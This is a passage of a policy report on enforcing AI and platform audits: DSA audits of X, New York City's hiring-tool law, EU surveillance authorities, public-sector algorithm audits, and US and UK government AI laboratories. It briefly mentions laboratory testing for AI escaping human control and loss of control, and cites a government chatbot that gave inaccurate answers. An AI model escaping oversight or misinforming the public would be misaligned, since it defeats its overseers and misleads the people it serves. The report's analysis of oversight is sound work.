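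They want auditors to add tests with simulated users. In their example, accounts aged 14–17 and 18–25 with the same interests spend up to an hour a day on a platform for 20 days, and the researchers count the advertisements that match those interests. If the minors' accounts don't see significantly fewer than the adults' accounts, the researchers would conclude that the platform profiles minors. This test is too lenient, since the Act bans advertising based on profiling for known minors altogether. Suppose each group sees 1,000 advertisements. Adults who like gaming get 300 for games, minors who like gaming get 200, and other minors get 100. The platform passes because 200 is significantly below 300, but the gap between the two groups of minors suggests profiling. It isn't proof, because an advertisement can match the video instead of the viewer. The researchers acknowledge that simulated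 users don't behave much like real ones and that other teams have had trouble reproducing such tests.

### How X changed its auditor

Two firms have audited X in successive years, so an official can compare the auditors on roughly the same platform. FTI Consulting, which worked from March to August 2024, tested a tool for reporting illegal content that X had described as available only in the EU, and found that the tool worked worldwide. It also found that X appeared to enforce its rules differently for accounts with many followers or "verified" status. The Commission had been investigating X since December 2023, but FTI Consulting gave opinions even on the duties under investigation.

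Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that only X received negative opinions on assessing and reducing systemic risks. X's auditor, FTI, criticised gaps in its analysis of how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X said it had a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data, but did not give it to the auditors. It then refused to carry out FTI's recommendations in this area, arguing in part that the Commission might interpret the duties differently. X hired BDO for the next audit.

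BDO withheld its opinion on all ten duties under investigation, including those on which FTI had given a negative opinion. It gave a positive opinion, with or without comments, on 51 of the other 65. For the remaining 14, X reported that no occasion to act had arisen, so BDO examined only the design of X's procedures. One of the 14 was the duty to suspend users who frequently post plainly illegal content. X may deal with such users under its own rules instead, but an official could reasonably ask how a platform of that size went ten months without a single case.

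BDO's overall opinion was negative even though BDO had reached no negative conclusion on any single duty. BDO explained that the opinion would have been "positive with comments" without the ten gaps. Facebook and Instagram had the same problem with investigations that year, but their auditor gave no overall opinion.

Both firms checked whether X met the duty to keep the documents behind a risk assessment for at least three years. FTI reached no conclusion because it couldn't verify that X had created or kept the documents. BDO gave a positive opinion and recorded that X had preserved the assessment for at least three years. But the Commission only brought X under these rules in April 2023, so nobody could have observed three years of storage by June 2025. BDO may have seen a policy or setting that would keep the files that long. That would be fair evidence for such a recent duty, but it isn't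 what BDO wrote. X may also have improved its record-keeping between the two audits.

### What the switch shows about incentives

By replacing a critical auditor, a platform can remove the criticism from its latest audit opinions without fixing anything. The rules on auditor independence don't prevent this. BDO also belongs to an industry coalition, the European Contact Group, that advises firms to withhold opinions in many cases where the Commission is investigating. X could therefore predict, before signing the contract, how BDO would treat the disputed duties.

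The case doesn't prove why X switched auditors or that BDO softened its judgement to win the work. BDO followed guidance that other firms had already applied to other clients. X might also have preferred BDO's formal quality controls, since FTI had no single quality system across the firm. Of the 19 companies with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors in both 2025 and 2026, so at least one platform kept an auditor that had criticised it.

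Auditors do give paying clients negative opinions when the requirement is clear. In KPMG's figures for 2025, 43% of opinions were negative on the duty to promptly tell people what was decided about content they had reported and how to contest it. On the duty to identify systemic risks, 5% were negative, 45% were positive with comments, and in 18% the auditor reached no conclusion. An auditor can point to a missing notice, but has much less evidence to cite when a risk assessment seems thin. Platforms may also be better at assessing risks than at sending notices. Still, fear of losing clients alone would not easily explain the 43%.

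### The auditors' case for holding back

The European Contact Group mainly argues that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that liability matters too, because a clear opinion could clash with the Commission's later decision and expose the firm to a legal challenge. The law is also new. Duties on systemic risk had no settled benchmarks when the audits began, and only the Commission or a court can finally decide what "reasonable certainty" means. BDO warns that different acceptable measurement techniques can produce materially different results, which is true of every audit in this section.

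Holznagel replies that Article 37 contains no exception for duties under investigation, and that EY itself confirmed Meta's full cooperation. An auditor who interprets the law may be wrong, but so may a court of first instance. Holznagel sees the resulting disagreement as useful.

The auditors' argument justifies caution about the legal conclusion, but it doesn't justify skipping the tests. In the first round, KPMG gave no opinion on TikTok's general duty to protect minors and didn't examine TikTok's methods for determining age. It could have measured how often those methods failed, published the result, and let the Commission decide whether the failure rate was unlawful. In July 2026 the Commission accused TikTok of failing to meet the Act's safety standards for minors, according to MediaPost's *TikTok Safety Policies For Minors Violate Digital Services Act* (2026).

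### Three rounds of reports

KPMG calculates that between the first two rounds, the share of positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. For recommender systems, between 13% and 25% of first-round opinions were negative, depending on the duty, and none were in the second round. Some of this improvement is probably real, since more platforms now disclose the main factors behind their recommendations. But the share of negative opinions on the duty to notify people of decisions rose from 15% to 43%.

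The totals also leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. Suppose an auditor gives a platform positive opinions on 14 of its 20 duties, positive opinions with comments on four and negative opinions on two. The next year the Commission investigates the two failures, and the auditor withholds an opinion on both. The positive share rises from 70% to 78% and the negative share falls from 10% to zero, although the platform hasn't changed. Something similar happened to the negative opinions on X.

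KPMG's method also affects individual rankings. Wikipedia went from no negative opinions to the highest share of any platform. Its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the Act, and KPMG applied that opinion to every duty within the article. One negative opinion on complaint handling, which has six parts, would therefore count six times.

Companies were still publishing the third round on December 1, 2026, so a full comparison isn't possible yet. The clearest change so far concerns the protection of minors. The Commission published guidelines on this in July 2025, under which asking users for their age is not enough, and most companies now compare their measures with them. Scott and Jahangir report that Pornhub again refused to check ages across its whole site, arguing that checks would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected this reasoning, but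 it had also failed Pornhub the year before, so the guidelines may not be the reason. They do give other auditors a shared text to cite if they want to do the same.

### What the Commission did with the reports

Scott (2025) reports in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* that the Commission and national regulators reviewed the first reports to identify the most prominent and recurrent risks. Cases in which an audit led to enforcement are harder to find. KPMG counted 58 formal requests for information that the Commission had sent to platforms by January 2026, 15 of which led to investigations, but its count doesn't link any of them to an auditor's finding.

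In X's case, the Commission's investigation shaped the audit. BDO withheld its opinion on all three duties concerning X's public archive of advertisements. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because the archive lacked essential data and was hard to access. The Commission has since imposed larger fines on the shopping platforms AliExpress and Temu, bringing the total to €870 million (Scott (2026), in *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*).

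When a journalist asked for X's 2023 risk assessment, the Commission refused to consider releasing it, partly to protect the purpose of the independent audit. The European Ombudsman took the preliminary view that such a blanket refusal was maladministration. Outsiders need the assessment to judge whether FTI's criticism of it was fair.

On December 4, 2026, the Commission opened a six-week call for evidence on how the Act has performed, including how companies comply with it. More companies are about to come under the audit rules. In August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, along with the platforms Roblox and Reddit (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). All three have until the end of December to meet the extra duties. ChatGPT's auditor will have to judge an assessment of a chatbot's systemic risks, and OpenAI will write the benchmarks for it unless the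 Commission does so first.

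## Enforcing an audit law with a public agency's staff

The European Commission names the platforms that need an audit under the Digital Services Act. A city department that enforces an audit law for hiring tools has no such list, because any employer in the city might be using such a tool. Its staff have to find the tools, take complaints, read the audits, gather evidence and decide whether to fine anyone, and they have other laws to enforce.

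The New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, examined how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the city's AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. State auditors interviewed staff at three city agencies, made test complaints and rechecked 32 companies that the department had already reviewed. In December 2025 they called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper.

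### Finding the tools

Timko and Schmidt explain that the 32 companies came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. All of them had posted an audit, so the department was looking for violations among employers that had at least tried to comply. It could not have found an employer that used a tool without posting an audit.

The law allows the department to look for violations without waiting for a complaint, but the department rarely did. The state auditors tried doing so by searching recent cases at the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and complaints to the Federal Trade Commission for employers and vendors that the city's law might cover. Such a search doesn't depend on any technical standard.

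Gaps in the rules make enforcement harder even after the department identifies employers that use a tool. Suppose it learns that 200 employers in the city subscribe to the recruitment platform's ranking tool. Whether the law covers an employer depends on how much weight that employer gives the tool's score. Employers don't have to record this, so officials would have to question recruiters at all 200. If the rules required a one-page record of the weights, officials could rule out many employers from the records alone. The city could also have required employers to file their audits with the department, instead of only posting them on their own websites.

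### Taking complaints

The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. Applicants can complain only if they know that software scored them, which they would normally learn from the notice that the law requires. Employers that ignore the law probably don't send that notice, so they may draw the fewest complaints.

People who did want to complain had trouble reaching the department. The state auditors called 311, the city's telephone line for public services, and 75% of their test calls about hiring tools were misdirected. Timko and Schmidt report that in one case the service advised the caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Most of the test calls never appeared in the system as complaints about hiring tools, and the department's website didn't explain clearly how to file one. The 75% figure covers only the auditors' test calls, so the share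 of real complaints that were misdirected could be higher or lower.

A better standard for bias audits would have made no difference at this step, because a 311 operator only needs to know which department takes calls about hiring software.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That isn't very reassuring, given the problems with the complaint line. If 40 applicants called in a year and three quarters of the calls were misdirected, the department would hear from only ten people. It also declined the Comptroller's recommendation to find out why it received so few complaints.

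### Reading the audits

The department found one problem among the 32 companies, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential ones. These were potential problems because the auditors saw signs of violations that no full investigation had established, and employers might have been able to explain some of them. One poor audit could also account for several problems, so the figure doesn't show that 17 of the 32 employers were at fault.

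The potential violations concerned public posting, the auditor's independence, the data and method, and the quality of the audit. The table shows an invented example of each and what an official would need to decide whether it is a violation.

| Area | Question | What the official needs |
|---|---|---|
| Public posting | Does the summary give the date the employer began using the tool? | The employer's website |
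| Independence | Did the auditor also help to develop the tool? | Contracts and invoices |
| Data and method | Did the employer have too few historical records, which would permit test data? | The records, and a definition of "statistically significant" that the rules lack |
| Quality | Did the auditor leave out so many people of unknown race that the ratios mean little? | A limit on missing data, which the rules also lack |

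Missing standards make the questions about method and quality hard to answer, but the existing rules are enough to settle the other two. A missing date is especially easy to spot, and Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find a date for 86% of the audits they collected. If the 32 companies the department reviewed were at all similar, a reviewer with a short checklist should have found far more than one problem. Even the 17 problems the state auditors found looks low.

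The department had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for reviews, which was better than a short checklist, and it could consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation on technical questions. It used neither when it decided whether the 32 companies had broken the law. DLA Piper adds that the same lapse presumably affected other reviews.

### Getting evidence from the employer

A published summary can contain every required figure and still leave out the 200 applicants the platform's employment-gap filter removed. To discover the omission, an official needs the applicant records or a demonstration of the software. During a demonstration, the official could submit two invented CVs, identical except for a two-year employment gap in one, and see whether the software removes that one. The Comptroller recommended interviews, demonstrations and reviews of system documents, and the department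 has agreed to use them where appropriate.

The city's rules list what the published summary must contain, but not which working papers an auditor must keep or in what form. An official might get complete applicant records from one auditor and a slide presentation from another. Each time, someone has to work out which applicants the auditor counted and which version of the tool produced the scores. A standard audit file would save days on every case. Inspectors of financial auditors already get one, because auditing rules prescribe its contents.

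### Deciding and imposing a penalty

Missing standards cause the most trouble when the department has to decide whether an employer broke the law. It can fine an employer that has no audit, an audit more than a year old, or a summary without a required figure, but penalising an employer for a worthless audit is much harder. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The evaluation must test the tool for disparate impact, meaning unequal results for different groups, but it is "not limited to" that test, and the law doesn't specify what else it should include.

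The department could argue that an audit of randomly generated scores, like the one Gerchick and colleagues found, doesn't evaluate the tool at all, and it might well win. An audit that ran the tool on 300 real CVs from a different industry would be harder to challenge. The employer could reply that the rules set no requirements for test data, and a hearing officer would probably agree. A lawyer choosing between that case and one about a missing notice has good reason to pursue the second.

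The city could have filled these gaps itself, because the department wrote the rules. The department could still amend them, now that researchers have documented how auditors used the freedom it left them.

The department rarely enforced even the clearer duties, according to Timko and Schmidt's account of the state audit. The auditors also found that records of enforcement actions lacked detail and that the department didn't check whether employers had fixed the problems.

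### What explains the failures in New York

City staff and state auditors reviewed the same 32 companies under the same vague law and with the same gaps in the standards, but city staff reported one problem and state auditors reported at least 17. Most of that difference must have a cause other than the law or the standards. The comparison is rough, because the state auditors did not have to prove a case against anyone and could include doubtful problems that a city lawyer would have dropped. But this could explain the whole difference only if nearly all of the 17 were doubtful.

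The law's vague scope also explains little about the 32 companies, since they had already published audits. It matters more for employers that published no audit, because the department must show that the law covers them before it can penalise them for not publishing one.

The department blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints, and this explanation is at least partly plausible. According to New York City, the department licenses more than 45,000 businesses in over 45 industries and enforces laws on subjects ranging from work schedules to delivery workers' pay. Hearing Hearings, apparently an unofficial summary of a budget hearing, lists about 387 people on the department's own work in January 2026, and about 40 enforcement lawyers. It also lists a preliminary budget of $73.4 million for the following financial year, down from $75.1 million. If these figures are right, the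 department could never realistically have searched every employer in the city.

A lack of money is a weaker explanation for the poor review of the 32 companies. If carefully reading each company's audit took two days, reading all 32 would take 64 working days, less than a third of one person's year. The department had already written the workbook, and the technology office was part of the same city government.

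A lack of skills could explain why reviewers missed a flaw in an auditor's statistics, but not a missed date or a summary that was hard to find. The department had specialists to ask about the statistics, but reviewers may not have known enough to realise they needed help. Training or a compulsory second opinion would fix that, whether or not the audit standards improved.

Outsiders can't directly observe the department's will to enforce the law, but its choices suggest its priorities. It refused to study the low number of complaints, and it declined to set up a process for finding violations proactively or to investigate all 17 potential ones, though it might look at some. It had more attractive cases under other laws. Hearing Hearings records a $38.9 million settlement with Starbucks for violations of the city's work-schedule law. The city would need about 71 fines for hiring-tool violations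 to reach that sum, even if each were the theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. Managers who gave the hiring law few staff may have made a defensible choice about where workers would benefit most.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, training across its divisions, better tracking, technical advice and monitoring of the yearly audit deadline. These commitments and the commissioner's AI strategy of autumn 2026 suggest that the department had not simply lost interest. But they don't show how many hiring-tool complaints now reach an investigator, or what happens to them.

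The explanations also overlap, because each case takes more staff time when standards are missing. Suppose the department has 100 eight-hour staff days a year for this law. If an official can check a summary against fixed requirements in two hours, the department can check 400 summaries a year. If a dispute over test data takes a lawyer and a technical expert a combined three staff days, the department can handle only 33 disputes. A department short of money will avoid such disputes, and an observer may then conclude that it only lacks the will to enforce the law.

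The evidence suggests that poor procedures and low priority account for most of what went wrong in New York by mid-2025. Even with a perfect audit standard in July 2023, test callers would have ended up talking to the wrong agency and no one would have opened the workbook. Perfect procedures under the existing rules would have caught missing dates, late audits and auditors with forbidden ties, though the department would still have been unable to act against many useless audits. Missing standards would have become the main obstacle later, once the department had properly reviewed many audits and had to decide which were good enough.

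### Eight states or 2,000 authorities

Market surveillance authorities in the EU will face the same sequence of tasks for hiring tools and other high-risk uses from December 2027, but with stronger powers than the New York department. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists powers to access providers' documents, datasets and source code, require corrections and impose penalties. Any person or company can complain to the authorities.

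Authorities will also get some help finding the systems. Certain organisations that use high-risk AI must assess its effects on fundamental rights and send the results to the authority. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is drafting a common form for this and taking comments until 15 January 2027. With one form, an authority could sort the assessments by type of system and compare them, instead of searching websites as the students in New York had to.

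National governments had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. A week before the deadline, most were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the designations. Later counts vary widely. Marcelin (2026) counted eight single points of contact among 27 states in March 2026, in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. The law firm CMS concluded in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* that governments had complied. Other counts fall between these, with nine states in a June survey by the Future of Life Institute (2026) and 41 authorities in a September database described by Cabas Arráiz (2026) in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*.

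| Figure | Who counted | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 states | Marcelin | States with a contact point on the Commission's public list |
| 9 states | Future of Life Institute | States that have designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that assess products |
| 41 authorities | Cabas Arráiz | Market surveillance authorities with an identified role under the AI Act, in 30 countries |
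| About 2,000 authorities | CMS | Bodies that already check products under the EU's wider product laws, including regional ones |

When a state has several authorities, the single point of contact is the one that deals with the public and other governments. A government can have working authorities and still be missing from the European Commission's list, or be on the list before it has finished designating them. In spring 2026 the list had no entry for Denmark, Finland, Hungary or Malta, which the Future of Life Institute counts as having made both designations. It included Latvia, Luxembourg and Spain, which the institute regards as only partly done. Only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania and Slovenia were on the list and had also made both designations by the institute's count, and the Commission still marked Slovenia's decision as pending.

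The figure of 2,000 comes from the EU's general list of bodies that inspect products such as toys, lifts and cosmetics. The list includes Greece's recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. CMS sensibly reasons that whoever inspects a product will also have to deal with any AI inside it, but the AI Act's rules for such products don't start until August 2028. A toy inspector also has no authority over software that ranks job applicants, so a government has to assign somebody to supervise that software.

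The Cabas Arráiz database comes closer to counting those appointments, but it is probably incomplete, since Ireland alone has given the role to 15 existing bodies. It also covers Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which are outside the EU. The June survey is the most useful of the four for an official who wants to know whether another country has someone to contact about a hiring tool. It found nine states with both kinds of authority, 12 with a pending law, an announcement or only one authority, and six with neither. Germany and Poland still had bills before parliament in June, so the number of states with both has probably risen since.

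Designating an authority doesn't guarantee that it can act. Denmark, one of the nine, had named its authorities by August 2025. When the AI Act's transparency rules took effect a year later, the country still had no supervisor for them because a bill on the subject had lapsed at the March election, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). Johan Busse, chair of Denmark's data ethics council, pointed out that someone who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. A Danish business group also objected, because companies can't postpone their own compliance until the next parliamentary year.

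### Staff, money and expertise in Europe

The AI Act requires governments to give these authorities adequate money, staff and technical resources. The four counts don't measure whether governments have done so. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) noted in March that member states were still deciding how to structure their authorities and how many staff to give them. States that haven't settled staff numbers probably haven't trained their inspectors either.

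The best available staffing figure is for the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, not hiring tools. Its safety unit has only about 40 people, and limited staff and money have hampered enforcement of the Act, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). *Regulating AI Agents* mentions a proposal to expand the unit to 100 people. National authorities compete for some of the same specialists, and many will have less to offer them.

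The expertise available depends partly on which agency enforces the law. In Cyprus, Finland, Lithuania and Slovenia, the contact point is a communications regulator. Such a regulator's engineers may understand software well but have no experience with discrimination in hiring. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025), a study of supervised schemes where companies can test new AI, predicts that authorities will face a very steep learning curve because they must combine technical, regulatory and fundamental-rights expertise.

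Cabas Arráiz finds that 67% of the countries in the database are spreading the work across several bodies. This lets people who know medicine assess medical AI, but it can leave each body with too few AI specialists. A country with 15 authorities and money for 15 AI experts could give each authority only one expert, who would have no colleague to check a difficult test. A single team would avoid this, but its members would have to learn about medicine, banking and recruitment. Sharing a team between the authorities looks like a reasonable compromise.

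An authority can demand the source code of a high-risk system if the documents and data aren't enough to judge whether it complies. CMS doubts that most authorities could interpret the code, since it may be enormous and change continuously. CMS advises companies, which have an interest in keeping their code private, but its doubt is reasonable. For a hiring tool, an inspector would usually learn more from applicant records and a controlled test than from reading the code.

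Missing standards had little to do with the late designations, because a government can appoint an authority without knowing how it will test for bias. Denmark's gap, for example, came from an election. By June 2026 all 27 states had named the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the same Act. These were mostly existing institutions, such as ombudsmen and data protection authorities, so naming them took less political effort than passing a law and finding a budget.

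The Commission could press late governments by opening an infringement procedure, which can end in court, but this may be slow. EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026) lists formal letters to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland, which had not fully named authorities under the EU's deforestation law by the 30 December 2023 deadline. The letters went out almost three years after that date. At that pace, governments that missed the AI Act's deadline would get letters in June 2028, more than six months after the rules start to apply to hiring tools.

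Standards will matter more once the authorities start training inspectors. An authority that hires ten inspectors in January 2027 can teach them to check a provider's quality management against EN 18286, the one harmonised standard the Commission has cited, but it can't teach them an agreed test for bias because the committee is still writing it. In the meantime, the inspectors could learn general statistics and practise on real hiring records. They would then have perhaps two months to learn the official method before the first complaints arrive.

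## Examining AI with state auditors and government laboratories

State auditors examine the AI that government uses and report to a legislature or the public, while government laboratories mostly measure what the newest commercial models can do. Neither has to prove that anyone broke a rule, unlike an inspector who enforces an AI law.

### From inventory to recommendations

An audit of government algorithms usually starts with an inventory, because auditors can't choose what to examine until they know what agencies use. They pick the systems that affect the most people or money, set the criteria, test the systems, and send draft findings to the agency for comment. The final report makes recommendations, which the agency can normally decline. The auditors may return a few years later to check what the agency did in response.

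No AI standard sets a minimum accuracy for benefits algorithms, so auditors take criteria from equality and data protection law, general rules for IT security, the supplier's contract, or the agency's own business case. The international standards for supreme audit institutions allow this, provided the criteria suit the audit question and the auditors discuss them with the agency. The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK published a joint guide to auditing machine learning in 2020, and the US Government Accountability Office published a framework covering governance, data, performance and monitoring in 2021. The Netherlands Court of Audit built its own framework largely from existing rules and in 2022 applied it to nine government algorithms, six of which failed at least one basic requirement.

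Suppose a welfare ministry uses software to choose which benefit claims to investigate. The software flags 2,000 of 200,000 claims, and investigators find errors in 500 of them (25%). The ministry promised 40% in its business case, so the auditors can use that figure as a criterion, and the software fails to meet it. To estimate how many errors the software misses, the auditors have investigators check 1,000 claims chosen at random from the 198,000 it didn't flag, and 40 contain errors. This suggests about 7,900 undetected errors, or between 5,500 and 10,300 allowing for chance. The software therefore catches only about 6% of all errors, although a flagged claim is about six times as likely to contain one as a claim picked at random.

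Auditors can use the same records to detect unequal treatment. If investigators find errors in 240 of the 1,200 flagged claims from single parents (20%) and 260 of the 800 from everyone else (32.5%), the gap is far too large to be due to chance. It suggests that the software flags single parents on weaker evidence. Since most single parents are women, the auditors could report a possible breach of ordinary equality law.

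The auditors can do all of this without an AI standard, but they need reliable records of past investigations and enough staff time to check 1,000 claims that nobody suspected.

### New York City's incomplete inventory

New York City hasn't finished the first of these steps. In 2023, New York State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli published an audit of how city agencies governed their own AI between January 2019 and November 2022. The audit sample included the police, the schools, the buildings department and the child welfare agency. Agencies had to report some uses of AI each year but had no rules on how to use it.

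DiNapoli's office reported in a follow-up on 27 August 2026 that the city's Office of Technology and Innovation had only partly carried out each of the three 2023 recommendations, according to Smart Cities Dive. The recommendations were to adopt a common framework for AI, identify gaps in policy, and put policies in place to close them. The technology office still had no requirements for approving AI tools and no procedures for checking data quality or monitoring accuracy and bias, and agencies did not agree on what counts as AI.

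City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) credits the city with a steering committee, preliminary guidance on generative AI, and the beginnings of a process for assessing risk. But the city relies on agencies to report which AI tools they use, and it assesses risks on a "consultative or voluntary basis". An agency can leave out a tool because it doesn't think of the software as AI, or because it wants to avoid scrutiny. The technology office replied that its March report had listed a record number of tools. A longer list could mean fuller reporting, wider use or both, and it doesn't show how many tools are still missing.

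Auditors can estimate that number by comparing the list with a second source, such as purchasing records. If agencies report 60 tools, the purchasing records show 50, and 30 appear in both, the agencies reported 60% of the tools in the purchasing records. If they reported the same share of all their tools, there are about 100 in total (60 / 0.6), and 20 appear in neither source. The true number is probably higher, because a free chatbot that staff use informally is likely missing from both. Auditors can make this comparison without a technical standard if they have a working definition of AI and access to purchasing records.

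The city may soon have someone to do such checks. Laws the city council passed in 2025 require the administration to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyse agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and set up a process for public complaints. The office was due by June 2026. In the summer City Hall said it had budgeted for six positions, but it had announced little else about the office.

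State government has similar problems. DiNapoli's 2025 audit of four state agencies found central guidance and oversight of AI "inadequate", according to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*. Both governments could have written the missing rules for their own agencies, such as who must approve a new tool, without waiting for an international committee.

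### One questionnaire for twelve countries

Auditors in different countries can also agree on shared criteria. Twelve members of the European Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (EUROSAI) put the same questions to their governments for the *Parallel Audit on AI*, which EUROSAI published in 2026. Israel's State Comptroller led the work, and the other participants were the audit institutions of Albania, Estonia, France, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland.

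The institutions voted on topics through an online form and expanded the nine chosen topics into more than 92 questions. These asked for a yes or no, a figure or a longer answer, and the team later sorted the longer answers under common terms. The work ran from May 2024 to December 2025. Not every participant could answer every question, and some answers were hard to compare. For example, Switzerland's strategy may cover only the federal administration, while other countries have one for the whole nation.

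All 12 countries had a body responsible for overseeing AI, but about half had published guidelines on it, and fewer than half had a clearly defined AI budget. Every country lacked AI experts and depended on outside suppliers for some of its computing. Many governments reported that AI had made them more productive, but they did not consistently evaluate their projects, and they mostly measured efficiency when they did. A ministry that measures only staff time saved could count a chatbot as a success even if it gives people wrong answers.

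A common questionnaire makes the answers easier to compare, and the gap between having an oversight body and having guidelines is useful to know. But most of the questions are about preparedness, and a government could have a strategy, a budget and full guidelines and still run an algorithm that wrongly stops people's benefits. With only 12 countries, one different answer also changes a result by more than eight percentage points.

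Outsiders can check only part of the work behind the answers. The joint report includes seven national audit reports from six of the countries, and five other countries had not confirmed that they would publish theirs. The seven titles concern national strategies, preparedness and the general use of AI in government, not individual algorithms.

### Audits that tested the results

The New York City Comptroller, an elected city official separate from DiNapoli, went further in an audit of MyCity, the city's website for finding services and benefits. The audit found that the site's chatbot gave inaccurate information and inconsistent responses (New York City Comptroller, 2026). Its web version, *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System*, reports $100 million in spending on the whole system so far and a request for another $81 million.

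Auditors can test a government chatbot without an AI standard because the law often determines the right answer. For example, New York's shops generally have to accept cash, so a chatbot that tells a shopkeeper otherwise is wrong. Auditors can test consistency even more easily, by asking the same question several times in slightly different words. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong. Auditors still have to decide how many wrong answers are acceptable.

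An earlier audit by the same office shows how to test a system when the right answers are less certain. In June 2024 the office reported on ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that the police use to detect gunfire. Software classifies each bang, the company's staff review it, and the police receive an alert. The auditors compared the alerts with what officers recorded when they arrived. In June 2023 officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), judged 47 unfounded (5%), and found no proof either way for the other 771 (82%).

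The 13% is a minimum, because someone can fire a gun and leave no casing, victim or witness. If all 771 unconfirmed alerts were real gunfire, 95% of the alerts would have been correct. The test therefore didn't establish the system's accuracy, but it showed that officers usually found no evidence of a shooting, which matters to a police department deciding how to use officers' time.

The audit also revealed a weakness in the criterion the police had been using. The contract's target of detecting 90% of outdoor gunfire measured missed shots but not false alarms, so a system that sent an alert at every loud noise could meet it. Auditors who had checked only whether the vendor met its contract would have learned little about the alerts where police found nothing.

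### The laboratories' mandates and money

Government laboratories test AI systems much more often than state auditors do, but the two groups test different systems. The main American laboratory for advanced models belongs to NIST, the national standards institute. It started as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and in autumn 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

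An official presentation from March (NIST, 2026) lists the centre's priorities as spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, and helping to deploy American AI securely and protect it from adversaries. None of these priorities is to protect job applicants, patients or benefit claimants. The centre's staff test models' general abilities in software, reasoning and mathematics, their potential for misuse in hacking, chemistry and biology, and how well AI agents resist attack. They also quickly assess new Chinese models. The centre chairs a government taskforce on national security risks whose members include the National Security Agency and the departments of Energy and Homeland Security.

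*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November carried by ABC News, puts the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The centre also had no permanent director, as the government hired and fired one within days in April and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that politicians could alter or suppress its findings, while others think closer ties could bring it more influence and funding.

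Congress may establish the centre in law and authorise its funding. The House science committee advanced a bill to do so on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Outsiders still cannot easily see the rules for government testing. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* (2026).

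Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is larger. It had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and, if the Associated Press comparison is right, has an annual budget of about $80 million. It concentrates on advanced AI too. In March 2025 it set out its approach to preventing misuse and loss of control, and the following month it announced 20 grants for research on making society more resilient to AI. Its mandate also allows work on other subjects. According to UK AISI, its research partnership with Google DeepMind covers AI's effects on economic activity and people's emotional lives, as well as ways to monitor a model's reasoning.

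Both laboratories get access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements with developers, and those agreements influence what the laboratories test. Microsoft's agreements, for example, deal mainly with national security and public safety, according to *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. A hiring-software vendor with no such agreement has little reason to give either laboratory access.

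The two also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in November 2024. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists its ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In February 2026 the network published areas of agreement and open questions on automated testing, and it met again in Seoul in July. Some members have wider interests, and South Korea and Singapore have jointly tested whether AI agents leak data, which could happen in any office, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site.

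### What the laboratories published in 2026

People who think governments neglect everyday AI often claim that the laboratories concentrate on severe-risk testing, which tests whether advanced AI could help with weapons or major cyberattacks, or escape human control. The table uses the laboratories' publications as a rough check. It sorts the 12 entries in NIST's list of the centre's work from 13 February to 24 November 2026 and four consecutive posts by UK AISI from around July.

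| Subject | US centre | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | 3: measuring how much AI helps its users; handling incidents during training and testing; hacking ability of the Chinese model Kimi K3 | 2: the same Kimi K3 test; an incident during a cyber test |
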